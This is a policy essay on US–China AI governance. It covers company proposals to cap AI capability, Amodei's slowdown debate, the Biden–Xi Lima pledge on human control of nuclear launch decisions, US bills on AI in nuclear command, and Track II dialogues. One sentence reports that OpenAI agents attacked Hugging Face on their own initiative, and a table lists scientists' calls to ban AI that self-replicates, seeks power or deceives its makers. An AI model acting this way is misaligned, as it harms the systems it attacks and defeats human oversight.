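On 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people," in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on a limit and not pass it until they had adequate safeguards, then agree on the next one.

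The proposal is about companies. Altman and Brockman mention national rivalry only in general terms, writing that "countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems." That describes the obstacle to a deal with China but offers no way around it.

Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which loss does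 not capture.

Kaplan writes about how to measure AI, not about China, but his objections would matter even more in dealings with Beijing. OpenAI and Anthropic hire from the same pool of researchers, and a company that cheated would risk an employee exposing it. The US government would have no such protection if a Chinese company reported a flattering number. A measure that companies can manipulate is a poor basis for a treaty between rivals, at least until inspectors can calculate it themselves.

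### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

Amodei's September essay is the best-known attempt to argue for both. He wants AI companies to slow down because their systems are improving faster than anyone can make them safe. He also writes that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger." *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes that passage at length.

The two claims are logically consistent. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei treats the American lead as the limit on how much companies in democracies can slow down.

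But the US lead may be too short. Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. A nine-month lead falls at least three months short of that, unless China slows down too or the United States lengthens its lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Amodei wants to try both, but holding firm on chips makes it harder to get China to agree to slow down. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit.

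Anthropic argues, in a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, that safety talks with China are most likely when the United States is ahead, which would suggest that the conflict is smaller than it looks. A country that is behind may have more to gain from an agreement, but it may also see the leader's slowdown as its chance to overtake, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, sees a deeper contradiction: Amodei describes AI as something that may escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state when he discusses China. This is not quite fair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and could dominate democracies militarily if they kept it. His remark in that passage that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks is weaker. In the same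 essay, he reports incidents at OpenAI and at Anthropic itself, and calls for a slowdown because prevention has not kept up.

Bauschard also suggests that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to pull decisively ahead, they might act against Taiwan, or against the American projects themselves, before it was too late. Amodei counts a longer lead as extra time for safety, but on Bauschard's view some of that time would be more dangerous than the same months would have been with a shorter lead.

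Other critics attack Amodei from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks any slowdown helps Beijing. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war and notes that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China." A freelance policy adviser makes a more practical complaint in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The adviser thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential."

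Amodei seems to have moved toward cooperation during 2026. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he could not see how anyone would convince authoritarian countries to stop. By September he wanted governments to try to slow down together, though he still doubted how much was possible.

### Who gains from the rules?

Many people suspect that AI companies ask for safety rules because the rules would hurt their competitors. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell closed models that compete with free ones. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

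Some in China are also suspicious of the warnings about China. A Global Times article, republished by People's Daily Online as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed Amodei's September remarks to commercial interests. A state newspaper has its own reasons to discredit a supporter of chip controls. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is harder to dismiss because he is worried about AI too. In a blog post that spread widely in September, he predicted that AI would soon match him at his own specialty and said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." But *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. An engineer like Liu might well accept that the threat is shared and still reject a solution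 that Anthropic designed.

Companies can profit from the race framing as well. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the framing benefits the people who promote it. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, warned of a Chinese victory in an essay opposing safety regulation. Delangue has a stake too, since his company's business depends on open models.

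So financial motive is not a basis for choosing between the two framings. It is more useful to ask which requests would help the large companies. Licensing, expensive tests, and chip controls that hold back Chinese competitors probably would. It is hard to see how Anthropic would make money from human control over nuclear weapons or a hotline between governments, and a ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most. But Bengio also supports licensing, and he doesn't sell a competing model. Amodei has opened Anthropic to outside evaluators before any law required it, which is some evidence of sincerity, though a rich company can afford this more easily than a small one.

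## What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear launch decisions?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's summary of the meeting, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This was the first of the advocates' requests that both Washington and Beijing accepted.

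The nuclear commitment is a single sentence that doesn't mention AI. Its connection to AI comes from the sentences before and after it. In the sentence before, the two leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems," improve safety and cooperate internationally. In the sentence after, they stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." The nuclear sentence is more useful because it reserves a particular decision for people, whereas almost any military could describe its own AI program as prudent.

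Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* adds that it was new for China in any setting. Asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House transcript. He worried about the "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field, and said "you need to start somewhere."

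So Sullivan valued the sentence mainly as a first step. When another reporter asked if he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had just won the election, would act on it, he replied, "No, obviously not."

### The Chinese account

Each government published its own account of what Biden and Xi agreed. The two leaders did not sign a joint statement, so the best way to check what they agreed is to compare those accounts.

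The sentence on nuclear weapons is nearly identical in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control instead of affirming it. The Chinese readout also mentions international cooperation and "AI for good for all," but leaves out the risks of AI systems and the call for prudence with military AI.

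Both points appear in a longer account that a ministry spokesperson released a few hours later, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). In it, the presidents affirm the need to "deal with risks of AI systems" and to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" toward AI in the military. Beijing had therefore not rejected the two points, even though the first Chinese text omitted them.

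The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, found that the American readout mostly repeated the one from the previous year's summit, with the nuclear sentence as the notable addition. Xi gave more attention to American limits on chip exports, attacking the policy of "small yard, high fences," the Biden team's phrase for tight controls on a small number of advanced technologies. Sullivan said that Biden had defended the controls and that his team would urge the next administration to keep them. The two governments kept competing over the chips that AI needs even though their presidents had agreed on a common danger.

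### How the two governments got there

At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Press reports had predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but the two leaders announced only the talks.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry official in charge of North American affairs. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to AI technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Biden left office without a second round.

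The two governments cooperated more smoothly at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored along with more than 100 other countries. The United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution, adopted that July, on helping developing countries build their AI abilities. Both resolutions are non-binding and deal only with civilian AI. They gave the two governments some practice in endorsing each other's language on AI but did not bring them closer on nuclear weapons.

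The nuclear language came from the United States and its allies. In June 2022, Britain promised in its policy on military AI to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. That summer, the United States, Britain and France told a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that they would keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains a similar commitment. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment.

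China at first declined. In July it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In September, governments held a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that nearly 100 countries took part and that the summit's declaration was non-binding. About 60 countries adopted it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, but China did not.

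Xi accepted the principle two months later. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months before that. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed, he said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The wording may partly explain China's change of position. The Seoul declaration repeated the allies' language about every action critical to informing and executing a launch decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China was then building satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles, and a promise about how it would process their warnings would have restricted it more than a promise about who gives the order. But Beijing has not explained the change, and Xi may just have preferred to make such a promise to the American president rather than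 to a conference.

### What the sentence covers

We can see more clearly how a decision differs from the actions that inform it by following a hypothetical attack on the United States from the first warning to the American response.

An infrared satellite might detect heat in western China that could be from rocket engines. If the heat came from missiles, they would arrive in about half an hour. Software already helps distinguish launches from forest fires and reflected sunlight, and a more capable AI system could do this faster and with fainter signals.

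Officers at a warning center then must judge whether the attack is real, how many missiles are coming and where they will land. An AI system could combine the satellite data with radar tracks and intelligence reports, and estimate the probability of an attack. A Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, may have prevented a nuclear war at this stage. In September 1983 his computers indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

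The promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima would allow a machine to do Petrov's job. He was responsible for telling his superiors whether the Soviet Union was under attack, and he never had the authority to use nuclear weapons.

If the officers believe the warning, senior commanders call the president and present options, such as waiting, striking missile bases or striking more widely. AI could draft these options, estimate how many people each would kill, predict how China would respond and recommend one. The president might have only a few minutes to decide. People tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias, and this is likely to be worse when there is no time to check. A president who approves the system's top option because it reports 98% confidence has still made the decision, at least formally.

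The president then gives the order by choosing an option and proving his identity with a code. This is the only step that the Lima sentence clearly reserves for a person.

The Pentagon turns the order into a short coded message and sends it to submarine, bomber and missile crews, who check the codes and launch. AI could find a working route through damaged communication networks or help confirm that the message is authentic. Under the Biden-Xi agreement, it could arguably even replace the crews, since a human would already have decided to use the weapons. The allies' 2022 pledge would make that harder to justify, because it also covers carrying out the decision.

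A leader could also decide in advance. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act before anything launched. Suppose a country built a version without the officers, a president switched it on during a crisis, and it fired a week later. Biden and Xi did not define control, so their agreement leaves open whether a human would have controlled that decision. They also did not say whether the person in charge must have time to think, or any information that has not passed through an AI system.

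### What is a promise like this worth?

As law, nothing. The statement is not a treaty, the Senate never voted on it, and either country can abandon it without notice.

Neither country can verify it either, since governments guard few secrets more closely than how they would order a nuclear strike.

Verification matters less for this agreement than it would for a limit on building AI, because cheating brings little benefit. A country that secretly trains a more powerful model may overtake its rival, but a president who secretly lets a machine launch his missiles mostly gives away his own power. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders and wants retaliation to be automatic. Even that government would have a reason to tell the other side, because the system can deter an attack only if the other side knows about it.

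But the agreement was easy to keep, so it is weak evidence that the two countries would accept a harder one. The United States had already adopted the policy, so it gave up nothing in Lima. Neither government slowed any AI project, admitted an inspector or let its rival catch up. Advocates can cite the statement to show that Washington and Beijing can name a common danger together, but not to show that they would hold back when that required a sacrifice.

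The history of similar promises is mixed. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their countries' nuclear missiles at each other. Nobody could verify the change, either side could have reversed it within minutes, and no arms control treaty followed. China has since greatly enlarged its arsenal.

Supporters of unverifiable statements have a better example from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each country's inspectors into the other's bases. Much else had changed by then, so little of the credit for the treaty belongs to the declaration, but the phrase has lasted. Xi echoed it in Lima when he said that a new Cold War "should not be fought and cannot be won." The five main nuclear powers repeated the original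 in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at using nuclear weapons.

A statement can still influence decisions inside a government. An officer who opposes an automated launch system can point out that the president has publicly promised the opposite, and a leader who wanted to approve the system would have to break or reinterpret that promise. Diplomats can also use the agreed wording to raise more detailed questions, such as how much time a human needs to decide or whether AI may rank a president's options. American and Chinese experts who meet unofficially to discuss military AI can do the same.

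It is too early to say how much of this has happened. Sullivan was careful in Lima not to predict further steps. In November 2026, the Trump administration reached an understanding with China on AI in military decisions, so the two governments were still addressing the subject after the change of president, but that doesn't show that the Lima statement led to the new understanding.

### The same principle in American law

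Members of Congress tried to require human control of nuclear launches by law before Biden and Xi discussed it. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) reported that Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, introduced a bill with Republican Representative Ken Buck in April 2023. It would have banned spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control." The ban also covered letting such a system select nuclear targets, according to the summary of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals.

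Reporters and sponsors called the bill bipartisan, but Buck was its only Republican sponsor. The Senate version, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, lists the Democrats Markey, Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley and the independent Bernie Sanders. Truthdig's *Senate Bill Aims to Prevent AI from Launching Nuclear Weapons* notes that the bill cited the Pentagon's own 2022 policy, so the principle was hardly radical. The sponsors wanted a law because a later administration could change the policy without Congress.

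The bill never passed. Markey tried to attach the ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Fox News reported that the ban was among more than a dozen amendments he filed, and that his office said the package would also advance nuclear disarmament and move money from nuclear weapons to vaccine research. Few Republicans would want to support that package. Lieu's House amendment on human control had support from both parties, according to Kasperowicz in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*. Senior military leaders told Fox that they already followed the principle of human control.

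Congress adopted a milder version in the defense act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, five weeks after Lima. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It goes further than the Lima sentence by covering carrying out the order as well as giving it. But it is a statement of policy and, unlike the 2023 bill, does not cut off any funding.

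The same provision supports the use of AI in early warning networks, strategic communications and planning, which are most of the other steps in the imaginary attack. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents this combination as an achievement. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, helped develop the provision with the armed services committees of both chambers.

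Democrats returned to an outright ban in 2026. On 17 March, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced a bill that would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans or to kill without human authorization (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). The bill (U.S. Senate, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*) opens with the statement that the armed forces "must aggressively adopt" AI. A senator who supports both adoption and limits can argue that she is helping the military compete while banning uses it does not want. The Pentagon said it already complied with her proposed limits, according to Newswav.

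In June the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee included in its draft of the 2027 defense act a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text, the version the committee works from. The week before, Slotkin had told NOTUS that being in the base text meant the two parties agreed (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

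Biden and Xi agreed on something narrower than the 2023 bill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed on 2 June to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. Its draft, like the Lima statement, protects human control over the decision to launch but still allows AI to help shape the choices a president sees. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft said Gillibrand's bill was not a general ban either, calling it "misleading" to suggest that it would prohibit the military's use of AI.

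Democrats wrote nearly all of these proposals, and Republicans accepted the idea once it was part of a large defense bill that also urged the Pentagon to use more AI. Republican votes for the bill are weak evidence of how the party would treat an agreement with Beijing, because a rule for American forces doesn't require trusting China. A senator can support such a rule just because he wants the president to stay in charge.

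The ban had not yet become law that autumn. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense act, but only the committee had approved the Senate's. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that senators were still seeking changes on 12 November, over an unrelated plan to develop weapons technology with Israel.

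## What have unofficial US–China dialogues on AI achieved?

American and Chinese experts had been holding private talks about military AI for five years when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The experts had already agreed that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and some of them have since claimed credit for the presidents' statement of the same principle. They probably helped, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

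### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The best-documented series grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. People from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested a regular dialogue on AI to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the talks from that October, the South China Morning Post reported. The Tsinghua center had counted 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams meet in neutral countries, and two private foundations have funded the work.

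Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, described its methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The teams published nothing for the first few years. They began by exchanging memos on how each thought AI could fail. Meserole wanted to counter the argument that caution at home would be wasted because the other side did not understand the dangers and would take no precautions, and the memos made that argument for rushing harder to believe.

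In a stag hunt, such evidence about a rival can persuade a country to hold back. But the memos went to experts rather than to the presidents, who needed convincing.

The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which military AI caused an accident, without specifying which country's AI it was. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their proposals showed what each side feared most.

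The teams also worked on a glossary, and in Munich in February 2024 they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction." They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains, and did not try to write joint ones.

### The scientists' statements

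The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) involve more computer scientists than military specialists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the series in 2023. Participants also come from Britain, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere, so the dialogues are not strictly between the United States and China. The organizer, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from AI companies, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Each of the five meetings produced a signed statement.

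| Place and date | Some of the signatories | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Max Tegmark, Zeng Yi | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
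| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Fu, Xue, Dan Hendrycks | Safety tests before and after release, and limits on AI behavior that outsiders can verify |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

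IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Hendrycks among the Shanghai signatories. He also co-wrote the strategy that relies on threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, so someone can evidently support both deterrence and a joint statement with Chinese scientists. Another signatory, Wei Kai, works at a research academy under China's industry ministry.

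In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists worried mainly about AI that deceives people or escapes their control. At the London meeting, held at the Royal Society according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they concentrated instead on misuse. They warned that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only governments can manage now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists mentioned loss of control as a future challenge. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is easier to present as a shared danger, since neither government has to slow its own projects to oppose it.

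After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their proposed ban to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm," according to the organizers. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang, a founder of the series, said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the statements when writing policies and regulations, though he did not name a policy in that remark.

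### Other talks, 2023–2026

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, takes part in a separate series of dialogues on military AI. The group met in Thailand in May 2024, the same week as the official talks in Geneva. In one of its exercises, described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an algorithm's mistake causes a weapon to kill a pilot from the other country. The participants concluded that nobody would believe that explanation. They then drafted standards for testing AI weapons and discussed how a country could investigate an accident in a way its rival would trust.

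Samm Sacks joined several unofficial talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington includes AI in a dialogue on economics, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Shanahan said he had noticed a change among the Chinese participants, who see China as behind in some areas of AI but now think the subject is too important not to discuss.

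Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three Americans, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing that April arguing for cooperation against loss of control over AI, as they recount in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). They suggested watching for early signs of such a loss much as intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack. They met officials as well as researchers, so the trip came close to Track 1.5.

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, may also have tried to start talks on AI. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, shortly after turning 100 (Xinhua, *Xi meets with Henry Kissinger*, 2023). The Nixon Foundation credits him with working, at 100, to start AI arms limitation talks between the two countries, and that October he and Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). The timing is consistent with his having raised AI with Xi, but doesn't prove that he did.

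### From a private room to a government policy

Experts in these dialogues usually start by defining terms. Shanahan recalled that the Americans and Chinese misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions. In 2018, China had proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that covered only those nobody could stop once activated. If two governments banned "autonomous weapons" but defined the term differently, each could sincerely accuse the other of cheating.

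Once the experts understand each other's terms, they can try out wording. A failed proposal does their governments no harm, because no official made it. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability." Trust also helps, and Meserole put a lot of weight on dinners and side conversations. Someone who has known a counterpart for five years is more likely to tell him that Beijing would never accept a phrase.

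The experts then have to reach people in power. The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterward. A former senior official in the group said anonymously that he and Shanahan could also brief old colleagues "over a beer." Officials may welcome this because, as Edelman pointed out, they rarely have time for 50-page studies of their own.

Finally, a government has to adopt the idea. The clearest account of this concerns military communication, not AI. China cut off talks between the two armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that her team floated ideas in Track II meetings about how to resume the talks, at what level and on what topics. The officials then took the ideas back into formal negotiations, and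 in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

When she gave this account, Beran was about to become president of an organization that runs Track II dialogues, but she had been in government during the episode and was describing her own work. In her example, officials came up with the ideas and the experts' meetings were a safe place to test them, which is a more modest role than inventing a policy and persuading two governments to accept it.

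### Did the experts shape the Lima statement?

Some participants say the dialogues helped produce the agreement on nuclear weapons. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose foundation helps pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, traced the agreement to the publication of the glossary. Shanahan told NPR that it was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level." Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had earlier run policy at Biden's Pentagon, was more careful. He said the talks had revealed this area of agreement, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it.

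The documents support parts of this. In the spring of 2024, Brookings published the two teams' common understanding that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons." So Chinese experts had accepted this principle in print about half a year before Xi accepted it in Lima.

They had also accepted a narrow version of it, which covers only the decision itself, as the presidents' sentence does. The pledge by the United States, Britain and France is broader. If Fu's team told Beijing what it had agreed to, and Kahl's told Washington, the negotiators would have known which version both sides might accept. But no public record shows that this happened, and the phrase is simple enough that two groups could have arrived at it separately.

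Forrest's explanation does not fit the dates. The teams published the glossary in August 2024, but Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the officials must have started by the autumn of 2023.

The American government apparently did not get the idea from the talks either. It had its own policy by 2022, and in June 2023 Jake Sullivan announced that it would seek a global accord to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. That November, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported signs that China was receptive.

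If the experts made a difference, it was probably in Beijing. Sullivan writes that Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia, China's partner, had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to depart from Russia's position to agree. Hearing the idea from a retired Chinese diplomat may have made Chinese officials less suspicious of it. But Sullivan does not credit the unofficial talks with the sentence. He calls such talks valuable but says there is "no substitute" for governments dealing with each other directly. Sullivan has an interest in defending his own work, and a Chinese negotiator's account would be better evidence than his or Shanahan's.

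Claims about other agreements have the same problem. The anonymous former official told DefenseScoop that the 2023 summit probably would not have produced a result on AI without Track II. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva. If so, the preparation was inadequate. Ryan Hass, who runs the China center at Brookings, called that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

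In May 2026 Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua center proposed better communication about major AI incidents, and four months later the two governments agreed on an incident channel. But Altman and Amodei also wanted incident reporting, so nobody can tell whose request influenced the agreement.

Experts have taken up questions that Biden and Xi left open. Sun Chenghao, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, wants the two countries to divide the use of nuclear weapons into steps and identify the risk AI adds at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He also suggests using Track II talks to work out which other strategic weapons the principle should cover.

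### The Pugwash comparison

In the 2024 Beijing statement, the scientists recalled that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The best-known example of scientific coordination is Pugwash, a series of private conferences named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from East and West first met in 1957.

Historians can trace one idea from a Pugwash conference to a head of government. The United States wanted inspections to check that nobody was testing nuclear weapons underground, but the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments that could record tremors without a foreign inspector present. Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept a few such stations in a letter to John Kennedy that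 December. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so the test ban treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

Historians also give Pugwash some credit for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, because American scientists had spent years explaining to Soviet colleagues why such defenses could speed up the arms race, though the conferences were one influence among several. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that outsiders had few ways to reach Soviet leaders, but that those who reached them could have a large effect, because the leaders could impose their decisions on everyone else. China is also centralized, so whom Fu or Yao can talk to may matter more than how many people sign a statement.

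The Pugwash scientists had a simpler task in one respect. Governments owned all the nuclear weapons, so the scientists only had to convince Washington and Moscow. Private companies build the most powerful AI, so they would also have to be persuaded or compelled.

### Criticisms

People who dismiss the idea of runaway AI rarely attend meetings about it, such as the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue have each signed at least three IDAIS statements, and Zeng and Xue were also Sanders's guests at the Capitol. Americans who cite Chinese scientists' alarm about AI may therefore be citing the same few people repeatedly. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are less open to this objection because their Chinese participants included Lu Chuanying, who said publicly that today's methods will not lead to human-level AI. Xiao replied that other Chinese experts strongly disagree.

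A harder problem is that Chinese participants may not be free to contradict their government. Lu and Xiao disagreed in public about technology, but on policy Lu described China as holding back from an AI arms race, a claim no one on the panel could check. Schneider observed that the United States had published its policies on military AI while the Americans were still waiting for China's. One reply is that this constraint makes the talks informative, because if Chinese experts will accept only what Beijing tolerates, Americans can learn what that is. This is useful to diplomats, but the constraint also undercuts the claim that independent scientists in both countries have reached the same conclusion.

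The experts also have no power to carry out what they agree on. In March 2024, the Beijing signatories asked for a ban on AI that can conduct cyberattacks, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economic dialogue, told NPR that governments had left a vacuum of leadership and that "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum," though he said they can gain time and lay groundwork. Bad relations also slow the experts down. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the Brookings–Tsinghua discussions "progressed haltingly" from 2019 to 2024. Still, experts kept meeting through a pandemic and a change of American president, while the governments held one meeting on AI in the same years.

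Americans in these dialogues also risk giving away useful military knowledge. A test that keeps an AI weapon from hitting the wrong target also makes it a better weapon, so an American who explains how to run the test may be helping China's armed forces. The anonymous former official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because he wanted the Chinese government to hear what they had to say and thought an intelligence report would get it there faster.

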